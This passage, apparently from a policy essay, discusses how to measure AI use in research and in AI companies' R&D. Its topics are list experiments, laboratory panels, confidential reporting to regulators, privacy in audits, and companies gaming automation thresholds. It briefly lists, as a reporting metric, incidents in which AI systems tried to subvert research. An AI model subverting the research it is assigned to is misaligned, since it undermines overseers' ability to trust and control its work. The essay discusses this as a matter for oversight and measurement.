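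Students seem more inclined to hide AI use than Prolific workers. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) found that the rate of cheating with AI among Vietnamese undergraduates was almost three times as high when measured by a list experiment as when measured by a direct question. Newton used a modified list experiment with students in the UK and estimated that 22% had cheated in the 2023/24 academic year.

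Another approach is to ask people about their peers. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students. About 60% admitted to using AI, but the students estimated that almost 90% of their peers used it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. KQED notes that the students may be hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The peer question is therefore a poor substitute for a list experiment.

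None of these trials asked researchers about their papers. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) asked 214 university teachers indirect questions, but all of them already used AI for work, so the survey couldn't estimate how many teachers do. A large conference could estimate AI use in its papers by sending every author a list experiment after announcing its decisions. Dividing the disclosure rate by that estimate would give *s*. This would work for common uses such as coding help, but not for a use in 2% of papers, because the error in an experiment the size of the Prolific one is more than four percentage points.

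### Following the same laboratories

Even good estimates of AI use can give a misleading trend if each year's papers come from different people. A research council could avoid this by recruiting a fixed panel of laboratories and asking them the same questions every few months. Many AI-generated papers from newcomers would then not distort the trend.

Panels also detect smaller changes. Suppose the share of laboratories using AI rises from 60% to 70%. With a new sample of 200 laboratories each year, the margin of error on that ten-point rise is about nine points either way. If the same 200 laboratories take part in both years, and 22 start using AI while two stop, the margin is under five points.

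The Prolific logs give an idea of what researchers can learn from such a record. They cover the same group of people for more than three years, and Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in the share of submissions with AI help.

Panels are expensive, and members drop out. The questions may also lead those who remain to keep better records of AI use, or change their behaviour in other ways. Better records would raise *s* and look like growth in use. A panel also becomes unrepresentative unless new laboratories join, and the most automated laboratories may be new. A panel would be most useful if some members also agreed to regular audits of their logs.

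### What AI companies could have to report

Journals have no power over research that companies never publish, so better data on AI R&D automation would require a separate duty to report. Current law seems to require little such reporting. Chan and colleagues describe two relevant laws as of March 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but a company could do this without reporting how much of its research is done by AI. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used for training, which doesn't show how much computing power the company's staff use to run agents.

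Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide aggregates. They consider four of their metrics promising for this: AI's part in major decisions, the division of computing power, the capital share of spending, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research. A regulator could then see each company's figures while competitors saw only the aggregates.

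With so few leading companies, publishing an average would tell rivals too much about each other while hiding important differences between them. If three companies average 40% on some measure of automation, a company at 30% can work out that its two rivals average 45%. The same 40% average could mean that all three are at 40%, or that one is at 90% and the others at 15%. The second case would be far more important to a forecaster. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would help, although insiders could probably guess which one it was.

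Confidential reports also need checking. Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate automation, but Chan and colleagues warn that a company could understate it to a government for fear of intervention. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the figures or collect the data themselves with a standard method, such as surveying each company's researchers. Outsiders can also estimate headcount and computing power from public sources, and a regulator could ask a company to explain any large discrepancy between these estimates and its report. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is a partial precedent for such checks.

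OpenAI has asked for a stronger rule, writing in September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors). It promised to continue publishing without such a law, while protecting security and proprietary information. That exception could cover nearly every metric that Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive, so the value of a law would depend on who decides what to withhold. OpenAI's post doesn't specify which figures companies should have to publish.

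In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, Pachocki (2026) goes further and calls for safety standards that companies must meet to continue development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. If the standards depended on how automated a company's research was, the reported numbers would affect what the company had to do to continue development.

### Paperwork, privacy, secrecy and gaming

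Researchers already complain about forms, and a grid of 21 tasks with two questions each would add to the burden. But most authors don't need to see it, because a journal with 10,000 submissions could give the full grid to a random tenth and a single question to everyone else. A thousand completed grids would be enough to estimate the use of AI for any common task to within about three percentage points.

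Privacy is a bigger problem for audits. Logs can contain unpublished ideas, patients' data and conversations unrelated to the paper. An auditor could run a classifier on the author's own computer and receive only a yes or no for each task, but the author would then control the files the classifier examined. Authors might accept a closer inspection if auditors signed confidentiality agreements and deleted the logs afterwards. Even that would expose too much for some medical or industrial research, and the auditor would have to report those papers as unchecked instead of dropping them from the sample.

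Trade secrets justify withholding some company data, but not all of it. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity, the capital share as moderate, and how companies divide their computing power as high. Companies could therefore publish survey results soon after collecting them and confidentially report how they divide their computing power. Publishing sensitive figures a year late would protect companies further, but the figures would then be nearly useless for forecasting a field that changes within months.

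Gaming is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose a law imposed extra safety rules once AI led half of a company's research tasks. The company could have a researcher click "approve" at several points in each task and reclassify the work as collaboration, even though the AI system did the same work as before. For journals, the best defence is to attach no consequences to the statistical form. A regulator can't do that if the number is meant to trigger a rule, so it has to make cheating harder by comparing measures that are difficult to fake together. For example, if the company's records showed one researcher approving 200 changes an hour, an auditor could work out that each got an average of 18 seconds of attention and count the work as AI-led.
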